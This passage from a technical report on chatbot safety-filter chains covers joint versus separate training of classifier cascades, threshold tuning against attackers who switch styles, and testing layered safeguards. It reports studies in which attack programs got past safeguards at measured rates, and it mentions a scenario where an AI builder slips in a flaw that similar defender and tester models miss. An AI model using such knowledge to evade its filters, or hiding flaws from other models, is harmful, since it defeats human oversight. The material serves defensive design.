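| Raykar and colleagues | Lung cancer survival, response to rectal cancer treatment, lung nodules | The same filters, trained in sequence | 16% to 51% lower cost, with little or no clear gain in accuracy on the two small datasets | Apparently searched together |
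| Lefakis and Fleuret | Faces and pedestrians | Viola-Jones cascade | About as accurate on faces, more accurate on pedestrians, similar computation | Fixed at 99.5% recall per stage |
| Chen and colleagues | Web search | Their own stage-by-stage starting point | Better results for the same computation | Set by a rule that drops 15% of items per stage |

Raykar and colleagues ran the cleanest test, using two small medical datasets. Joint training cut the cost of the tests patients needed from 45% to 37% of the cost of giving every patient every test in the lung cancer data, and from 70% to 59% in the rectal cancer data. The chance that the cascade ranked a random positive patient above a random negative one rose from 71% to 72% in the lung cancer data and from 76% to 79% in the rectal cancer data, but neither rise was statistically significant.

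These datasets cover only 82 and 78 patients, so each test group had about 25 people, six or seven of them positive. The team averaged results over ten random splits of the same patients into training and test groups. Splits that share most of their patients aren't independent, so the significance tests, including those for cost, probably overstate the evidence.

The third dataset is much larger, with 113 test scans and more than 30,000 possible lung nodules. The sequential cascade used 19.4% of the computation of a single classifier with all the features, and the jointly trained one used 9.5%. Adding a strong penalty on computation reduced this to 6.5%, with a slight loss of accuracy. Raykar and colleagues also report better detection with joint training than with sequential training of the same cascade.

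They searched a grid of thresholds for the best accuracy on the training data. They seem to have done this for the sequential cascade too, since they explain that sequential training has to start again for every combination of thresholds. With five stages and ten thresholds for each, that would mean about 100,000 rounds of training, while joint training needs one round before the search starts. But they didn't consider computation in the search. A developer who did so when choosing the sequential cascade's thresholds might have saved some of the same computation without joint training.

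The polyp experiment is harder to interpret. Siemens Medical Solutions' *System and method for joint optimization of cascaded classifiers*, a patent on Dundar and Bi's method, reports results for 201 test patients. Calculating features took 81 seconds of processor time per scan for the jointly trained cascade, 118 for the AdaBoost cascade, and 286 for a single classifier that used every feature. The joint cascade was significantly more accurate than the AdaBoost cascade (p = 0.002) and about as accurate as the single classifier. But the joint cascade had three linear classifiers and the AdaBoost cascade had five stages of another kind, which could explain some or all of the difference between their results.

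Lefakis and Fleuret's two cascades each had ten stages of twenty simple classifiers. At 95% recall, the joint version ran an average of 2.58 stages on each window without a pedestrian, compared with 2.27 for the Viola-Jones version. On faces, the figures were 1.49 and 1.35. Joint training therefore improved accuracy but did not reduce computation, the opposite of what Raykar and colleagues found on their small datasets. Some of the improvement probably comes from how the joint cascade combines its stages rather than from how it was trained. It multiplies their probabilities, so a strong score at one stage can make up for a weak one at another, while stages in the Viola-Jones cascade pass on only yes-or-no decisions.

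Qin and colleagues also report an advantage on face detection benchmarks over the usual practice of freezing the earlier networks.

### A stage-by-stage method that beat joint training

Chen and colleagues built a cascade for ranking web pages. They started with 5,000 small decision trees and chose the trees and weights for each of ten stages. Some of the features the trees use take 200 times as long to calculate as others. The test data came from Yahoo, and the researchers duplicated the irrelevant pages until only about 1% of pages were relevant. Harmful requests are similarly rare.

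Their program first builds the cascade one stage at a time, treating each new stage as the last. It then refits all the weights and thresholds to a joint loss. Refitting improved the balance between precision and computation and left six of the ten stages empty, so the finished cascade had four. Because the weights and thresholds changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much adjusting the thresholds alone would have helped.

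Even before the joint step, this cascade clearly outperformed the methods of Dundar and Bi and of Raykar and colleagues, both of which train all the stages jointly. Those methods require the designer to assign features to stages in advance, usually the cheapest first. In this task, a few expensive features were so useful that the best cascade calculated them in its first stage. The two older losses also have no preference for clearing an item early, because a product is the same in any order. (Raykar and colleagues' cost term does reward early clearance, but it can't move a feature to another stage.)

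Chen and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, using stages they defined, so the size of the gap may depend on those choices. The result still suggests that the first filter's input can matter more than whether its training accounts for the second filter. Someone building a safety chain might do better to try another kind of input for the first filter, such as the chatbot's activations, before setting up joint training.

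### How far partial measures go

The simplest step toward training the filters together is to train the second filter on what the first one escalates. Viola and Jones did this in 2001. Raykar and colleagues also did it in their sequential cascade, so the gains they measured are what joint training adds beyond this step. On the two small datasets, joint training improved accuracy very little and cut the cost by about a sixth, but on the lung scans it halved the computation. None of the four studies in the table tested a later stage trained on all traffic, so they don't show how much training on escalated traffic helps by itself.

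Training the second filter on requests that the first escalates requires more data. If the first filter escalates 5% of harmless requests, a developer needs 200,000 of them to get 10,000 training examples for the second.

Retraining the second filter can't correct a first filter that has learned the wrong rule. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmless requests, and the second filter would wrongly flag 100 of them, mostly programming questions. The first filter is so small that it can learn only one of two rules. One rule clears 5,000 everyday requests, including 10 of those 100. The other clears 4,000 programming requests, including 70 of the 100. Both rules send nearly every attack to the second filter.

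Training the filters separately selects the everyday rule for the first filter, because it makes 1,000 fewer mistakes than the programming rule, but the chain then blocks 90 harmless requests. Training them together would select the programming rule unless computation were very expensive, and the chain would block 30 harmless requests. Training the second filter on escalated requests might reduce the 90, but the first filter would still use the everyday rule.

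A developer could get this second kind of gain without changing the second filter. They would run it once over the first filter's training data, save its scores, and then train the first filter on the joint loss with those scores held constant. This is one step in the rounds of Dundar and Bi's program, and it would work even if the second filter were a commercial product that the developer can't retrain. The computation term is essential if the second filter gives only verdicts. Without it, a harmless request that the second filter clears has no effect on the first filter's training, so nothing trains the first filter to clear requests that the second would clear.

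The Gemini chain would suit such a test, because its second filter is an existing language model. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison of joint and separate training, so we can't tell from these two chains whether the savings in medical imaging carry over to safety filters.

Another option is to train only the small model. In 2025, Rabanser and colleagues fine-tuned small models to be confident on examples they get right and close to undecided on those they get wrong, so that the uncertain cases go to a larger model. Because the larger model takes no part in this training, the method can't account for that model's weaknesses, but it also doesn't make the small model depend on a particular larger one.

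Recommender systems can perform badly when their parts are trained separately. Large platforms use several fast programs to nominate a few items each and a slower one to rank the nominations. Hron and colleagues proved in 2021 that training the nominators independently can, in the worst case, leave the whole system no better than random recommendations. Much of their remedy was to divide the items well among the nominators, which resembles giving each filter in a block-if-any chain its own kind of harm.

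A developer can also leave a trained classifier unchanged and choose only where it may stop early. Pang and colleagues start with one classifier that adds up the scores from many small tests. If an item's total is so low that the remaining tests couldn't lift it over the threshold, the classifier clears the item without running them. The developer has to decide after how many tests to check the total.

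Suppose the classifier has 1,000 tests, and a checkpoint after r of them can clear all but 1 in r + 1 harmless items. A single checkpoint works best after 31 tests, and the average harmless item then needs about 61 tests. If the developer keeps that checkpoint and adds a second, the second works best after 178 tests, and the average falls to 40. Choosing both together puts them after 9 and 99 tests, and the average falls to 27. Pang and colleagues prove that, in general, earlier stages should be shorter when another stage follows than they would be by themselves.

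Here joint design saves a third of the computation without retraining. The same calculation would apply to an output filter that could stop partway through a long answer, as long as its later scores can't reverse a low early one.

Filters can also share computation. *OnionNet* (2016) describes two neural networks in which the second reuses features that the first calculated. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two networks' losses, so the first learns features that serve both. In early experiments with separate training, the second network was less accurate and needed extra adjustments to learn properly. A probe on a chatbot's activations also reuses the chatbot's features, but the chatbot was not trained to make them useful to the probe.

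### Why developers may still train filters separately

Training filters separately makes it easier to set targets for each one. *Detecting and Segmenting Adversarial Graphics Patterns from Images* (2021) describes a cascade of networks that look for deliberately misleading patterns at finer and finer scales. Its designers chose to train it stage by stage partly because they could then set a minimum precision and a desired recall for each level. They also argue that when all the networks are trained at once, the coarse ones can't guide the finer ones because their output is meaningless at the start. Chen and colleagues' method avoids this problem because its joint training step starts from a working cascade.

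Filters tuned separately are also easier to audit. According to the Siemens patent, joint training may leave some classifiers performing below their best, because it optimises the whole cascade. An auditor who tested one of these classifiers alone would find mistakes that the rest of the cascade corrects, and couldn't easily tell them from mistakes that it doesn't. Joint training may not be possible if different companies supply the filters, since it requires both filters' scores on the same labelled items and permission to change at least one filter.

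The strongest practical reason against training the filters together is that they change at different times. Anthropic has already moved its classifiers to a newer version of Haiku, and it needs a new probe for each chatbot because a probe works only on the activations of the model it was trained on. If the filters were trained together, changing one could mean retraining the other.

In the example with two rules, suppose the developer replaces the second filter with one that wrongly flags 50 of the 10,000 harmless requests instead of 100, and that most of the 50 are everyday requests. The everyday rule clears 30 of them and the programming rule clears only 5. Needless refusals therefore fall from 90 to 20 in the separately trained chain, which uses the everyday rule, but rise from 30 to 45 in the jointly trained chain, which uses the programming rule.

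## Keeping the chain tuned when attackers and traffic change

Settings chosen for one mix of requests can go out of date even if nobody changes the filters, because attackers move towards whatever the chain misses most often. A developer who replaces a filter knows that the chain has changed and can retune it, but attackers change the traffic without warning.

### Attackers who switch styles

Suppose a block-if-any chain faces two styles of attack. The first filter misses 10% of style 1 and 80% of style 2, while the second misses 70% of style 1 and 20% of style 2. If their misses are independent within each style, the chain misses 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of style 1 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of style 2. When 90% of attacks use style 1, the chain misses 7.9% overall. If attackers notice that style 2 works better and all switch to it, they get through 16% of the time.

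Tuning the thresholds jointly on the original mix makes this worse. Suppose each filter flags 1% of harmless items and the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as in the example with filters A and B. The chain then flags just under 2% of harmless items, and the developer can divide that total differently between the filters.

| Thresholds | Style 1 missed | Style 2 missed | Missed on the original mix |
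|---|---|---|---|
| Each filter flags 1% of harmless items | 7% | 16% | 7.9% |
| Best for the original mix | 5.9% | 20% | 7.4% |
| Best in the worst case | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

The best thresholds for the mix allot almost three quarters of the false positives to the first filter, because that filter catches the common style. The worst-case thresholds allot most of them to the second filter, so attackers gain nothing by switching styles. If attackers never switch, the chain misses 13.1% of attacks with the worst-case thresholds, compared with 7.4% with the thresholds tuned for the mix. The worst-case thresholds miss fewer attacks once about half of all attacks use style 2.

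A real filter's performance can vary this much between attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards with two attack programs. The first got past the strongest safeguard, a language model trained to detect harmful text, in 3% of attempts. The second succeeded in 19%, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts and did much worse than the first against the other six safeguards. These tests used a small, older chatbot, so the percentages may not apply to current products. Still, a developer who had used only the first program would have badly overrated that safeguard.

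To tune for the worst case using data, a developer can try every pair of thresholds as before, record recall separately for each attack style, and keep the pair whose lowest recall is highest. This requires enough examples of each style, because the lowest of several measured recalls tends to be too low by chance. The search also can't account for attack styles missing from the data.

The general problem is harder because attackers can respond to the thresholds in many ways. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes earlier work on choosing thresholds for several detectors against such attackers. That work used approximate methods because finding the best thresholds took too much computation.

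A filter can also help without catching an attack. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) notes that a low threshold forces attackers who want to stay unnoticed to make their attacks less effective. Recall on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure this benefit.

Choosing the threshold at random might also make attacks less effective, according to one study reviewed in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018). Repeated attempts would defeat a random threshold, as with the Gemini chain, so this approach makes more sense where attackers lose something when they fail, such as an account.

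### What robust detection proves

Robust detection is the branch of detection theory that looks for the best result in the worst case. Ho, Tay and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decentralized Detection and Social Learning in Tandem Networks*, apply it to tandem networks, in which each sensor also receives the previous one's verdict. The designer knows the distribution of readings only approximately:

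P = (1 − ε)P* + εR.

P* is the known distribution, R can be any distribution, and ε, the contamination, is the share of readings that may come from R. Harmful and harmless items each have their own ε.

The worst case is the least favourable pair of distributions, which *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) describes as the pair that a detector is most likely to confuse. Ho and colleagues prove that the designer gets the best worst-case result by building the network as if the readings came from this pair, whether the designer chooses all the rules together or each sensor minimises its own worst-case error in turn. *Minimax Robust Decentralized Detection in Parallel Sensor Networks* (2017) extends this approach to sensors that work in parallel.

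In practice, the least favourable pair limits how much evidence any one reading can provide. A chain that adds scores can do the same. In the earlier example, the chain blocks an item when 2x + 3y reaches 8.39, where x is A's score and y is B's. If an attacker gets B's score down to −3, A would have to score 8.7 for the chain to block the item, which practically never happens. The developer could instead count any score from B below 0.83 as 0.83, so that B can never lower the odds of harm more than about sevenfold. If the developer also raises the final threshold slightly to keep false positives at 1%, the chain catches about 16% of the attacks that completely fool B, and recall on ordinary attacks falls by only about half a percentage point.

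Ho and colleagues also find that if both harmful and harmless readings are contaminated, the network's worst-case error never falls to zero, however many sensors the designer adds. If only the harmful readings are contaminated, joint design can bring the error as close to zero as the designer likes, provided that extreme readings can be arbitrarily strong evidence of harm. Stage-by-stage design can't do this, because it tunes each sensor to reduce its own error. The early sensors therefore produce some false positives, and no later reading is strong enough to overrule them. Joint design can set every sensor to require such strong evidence that harmless items almost never trigger a flag, while a long series still has many chances to catch an attack.

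This case is similar to a safety chain, because developers have plenty of harmless traffic to learn from but can't predict the attacks. However, the proof assumes conditional independence, meaning that a disguise that fools one sensor is no more likely to fool the next. An attacker looking for a prompt that passes every filter is trying to break that assumption. The result is also about endless networks, so it guarantees little for safety chains, which are short.

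The advantage of joint design may shrink when the designer knows less about the attacks. In a numerical example, Ho and colleagues increased the contamination of both kinds of reading. The worst-case error rose towards 50% whether the sensors cooperated or each minimised its own error, and the gap between the two approaches narrowed. The example is only suggestive, because the sensors didn't know their positions in the network, whereas a developer knows where each filter sits.

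Preparing for every possible base rate is less useful. *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (Gül and Zoubir, 2016) studies detectors whose false positive and missed-harm rates are equal, which makes their overall error the same at any base rate. For a single detector, that error is at most 8.6 percentage points above the lowest possible error when harmful and harmless items are equally common. But with equal rates, filter B would flag 6.7% of harmless items. When harm is known to be rare, a developer can do better by keeping a limit on false positives and preparing for the worst attack style within that limit.

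### When one filter stops working

Joint thresholds also make each filter depend on the others. In the jointly tuned cascade of A and B, A escalates about 35% of harmless items and B flags 2.9% of those, so the cascade blocks about 1% of harmless items. If A goes offline and everything goes straight to B, B flags 2.9% of all harmless items, or about 29,000 per million instead of 10,000. With its stand-alone threshold, B would still have flagged only 1%.

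Keeping B's stand-alone threshold in case A goes offline would do more harm than good, though. At the same escalation rate, it lowers the cascade's recall from 81.8% to 71.0% all the time. If A is offline 1% of the time, the jointly tuned cascade's average false positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.02%. The developer can avoid even this increase by storing B's stand-alone threshold and switching to it automatically whenever A is unavailable.

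Tuning the filters stage by stage doesn't remove the danger. If A escalates 10% of harmless items and B then uses the full 1% allowance, B flags 10% of everything when A goes offline. The jointly tuned cascade flags only 2.9%, because its B relies less on A to clear harmless items.

In a block-if-any chain, losing a filter lowers recall instead. If A drops out of the jointly tuned chain, recall falls from 77.6% to 72.6%, compared with the 75.0% B would have caught at its stand-alone threshold. A cascade can also lose recall that retuning B can't recover if a disguise always gets past A, as could happen with OpenAI's topic classifier.

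### Whether another layer adds protection

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping defences so that if one fails, others still work. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections although none is fully effective alone. It also warns that layered defence is unlikely to be enough by itself.

The main objection is that the layers may fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same conditions.

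Dung and Mai then check seven AI safety methods for seven possible causes of failure. Three methods that are easy to add to current models share five of these causes, including a tendency for models to behave differently outside their training conditions. A method that works on a model's internal activations shares fewer of them. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Their analysis is exploratory and covers training methods, not filters, so it supports the general argument but doesn't show how much any two filters' weaknesses overlap.

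The same problem can affect testing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If similar models do all three, the builder can introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never looks for. A safety chain could have this weakness if similar models write the training examples, filter the traffic and carry out the red-teaming. The chain would then do well in tests because the red-teaming leaves out the same attacks that the filters miss.

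Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how little another layer can add. They attacked four pairs of safeguards as complete systems, and none let through fewer attacks than the better safeguard in the pair did alone. A system of six safeguards that excluded the strongest one let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Adding the strongest safeguard lowered this to 2.3%, but that safeguard let through only 3% by itself, and the difference could be due to chance. The full system refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts that look dangerous, while the strongest safeguard alone led to refusals of 35%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite published attacks that defeated a complete pipeline of safeguards.

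An extra filter is worth adding to a block-if-any chain if it catches enough of what the other filters miss to justify its false positives. Suppose 100 in every million requests are harmful, and the chain misses 1% of them. If a new filter catches half of those misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, then for every two million requests it would stop one more harmful request and refuse about 2,000 harmless ones. If missing one harmful request is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals, the filter isn't worth adding.

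The value of an extra filter changes if attackers switch to a style that the chain misses 20% of the time. If the new filter catches half of those misses, it stops ten harmful requests per million and adds about 1,000 refusals. If it catches none, it only adds refusals. Developers should therefore judge an extra filter on the attacks people would use after the existing filters blocked their first attempts.

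Adding a layer can be pointless even when the filters are independent. Gül and Zoubir consider identical filters with equal false positive and missed-harm rates, where the majority decides and a coin toss settles ties. They prove that going from three filters to four doesn't improve the result.

### Testing the chain and its parts

A developer has to test the whole chain as users will encounter it, with the same thresholds, order and software, because results for separate filters don't reliably predict how the chain will perform. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their six safeguards one at a time, 47% of the attempts got past all six. The assembled system let through 57%. In every comparison with enough data to show a clear difference, estimates from separate tests made the system look safer than it was.

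The developer should then remove one filter at a time and repeat the test. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's system, removing the strongest safeguard raised the share of successful attacks from 2.3% to 57%, while the refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts fell only from 83% to 82%. That safeguard therefore provided nearly all the protection and caused almost none of the refusals of harmless prompts. The other six are the obvious candidates for removal, although a new attack could change that.

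A fair comparison of the chain with and without a filter requires retuning the remaining filters. If a developer removes A from the jointly tuned cascade and leaves B's threshold alone, recall rises from 81.8% to 86.4%, which makes A look harmful, but false positives also rise, to 2.9%. Once the developer retunes B to bring false positives down to 1%, recall is 75.0%, so A contributes 6.8 percentage points of recall.

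Testing the chain without a filter is a better way to measure what the filter contributes than counting the attacks it blocks. On a second chatbot, which refused harmful requests more readily, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the final results were almost the same as with no safeguard because the chatbot would have refused most of those prompts anyway. Removal tests can also mislead if two filters catch the same attacks, because removing either one changes nothing, while removing both would let the attacks through. A developer who wants to retire several filters should therefore test the chain with all of them removed at once.

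### Trying a change in shadow

In a shadow run, a new version of the chain scores real traffic while the old version continues to make the decisions. This lets the developer measure the new version's false positives before they cause unnecessary refusals. Suppose each version flags 500 of a million requests, and both flag the same 400. The developer can find out which version makes fewer mistakes on flagged traffic by labeling only the 200 requests on which they disagree.

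A shadow run has to reproduce the whole path that a request would take through the new chain. If a new first filter escalates requests that the old one clears, the second filter must run on them too, or the developer won't know how many the new chain would refuse. The new version also can't score what would have happened next in a conversation that the old version stopped.

Attackers have no reason to adapt to a filter that isn't blocking anything, so an uneventful shadow run is weak evidence of robustness. A shadow run also misses harmful requests that both versions clear, so the developer still needs to audit random samples of cleared traffic. Before the new version goes live, red-teamers should attack it in a separate copy of the system with blocking switched on.

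### When to retune

A change at the front of the chain affects every later filter. Suppose new kinds of harmless requests raise A's average score on harmless items by 0.3 standard deviations. If its threshold stays the same, A now escalates 47% of harmless items instead of 35%. B still flags 2.9% of the harmless items it receives, but the cascade's false positive rate rises from 1% to about 1.3%. To get back to 1%, the developer could raise B's threshold until it flags only 2.1%, or search for a new pair of thresholds.

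The developer should therefore recheck all later thresholds after replacing an earlier filter, changing the chatbot or finding that traffic has shifted. A new chatbot affects some filters more than others. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, filters that use only the prompt blocked the same shares of attacks on both chatbots. The two probes, which use the chatbot's activations, blocked different shares, even though the team trained new probes for the second chatbot. An early-layer probe blocked 21% of plain harmful requests on one chatbot and 44% on the other. Output filters also need retesting, since a new chatbot writes different answers.

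The developer should retune the chain on both new and old attacks. If they adjust it only for this month's attacks, last month's may start working again.

Several signs can show that the chain needs attention before the next full test:

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The escalation rate drifts | The traffic, the chatbot or an early filter has changed |
| The last filter almost never disagrees with the one before it | The earlier filter escalates only obvious cases, or the two make the same mistakes |
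| False positives are far below the ceiling | The thresholds are too strict for the current traffic |
| Removing a filter makes no difference | Another filter catches the same items, or attackers now avoid what it detects |
| A few accounts send many requests that score just below a threshold | Someone is testing where the threshold lies |
| Audits find more harm in cleared traffic | Attackers have found a style that the first filter misses |

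Small drifts in the escalation rate are easy to detect. If a service receives a million independent requests a day and escalates 5%, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 0.02 percentage points. Real traffic also varies by time of day and day of the week, so the developer should compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

In a cascade, frequent agreement between filters is often a bad sign. When harm is rare, a sensitive first filter escalates mostly harmless requests, and the last filter should clear nearly all of them. In the jointly tuned cascade, B clears about 97% of the harmless items that A escalates. If B confirmed nine in ten of A's flags on ordinary traffic, A's threshold would probably be far too high, or B would be repeating A's mistakes.

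A fall in the number of flags is harder to interpret. Attackers may have given up or found a way through, and the developer can find out which only by auditing the traffic that the filters cleared.
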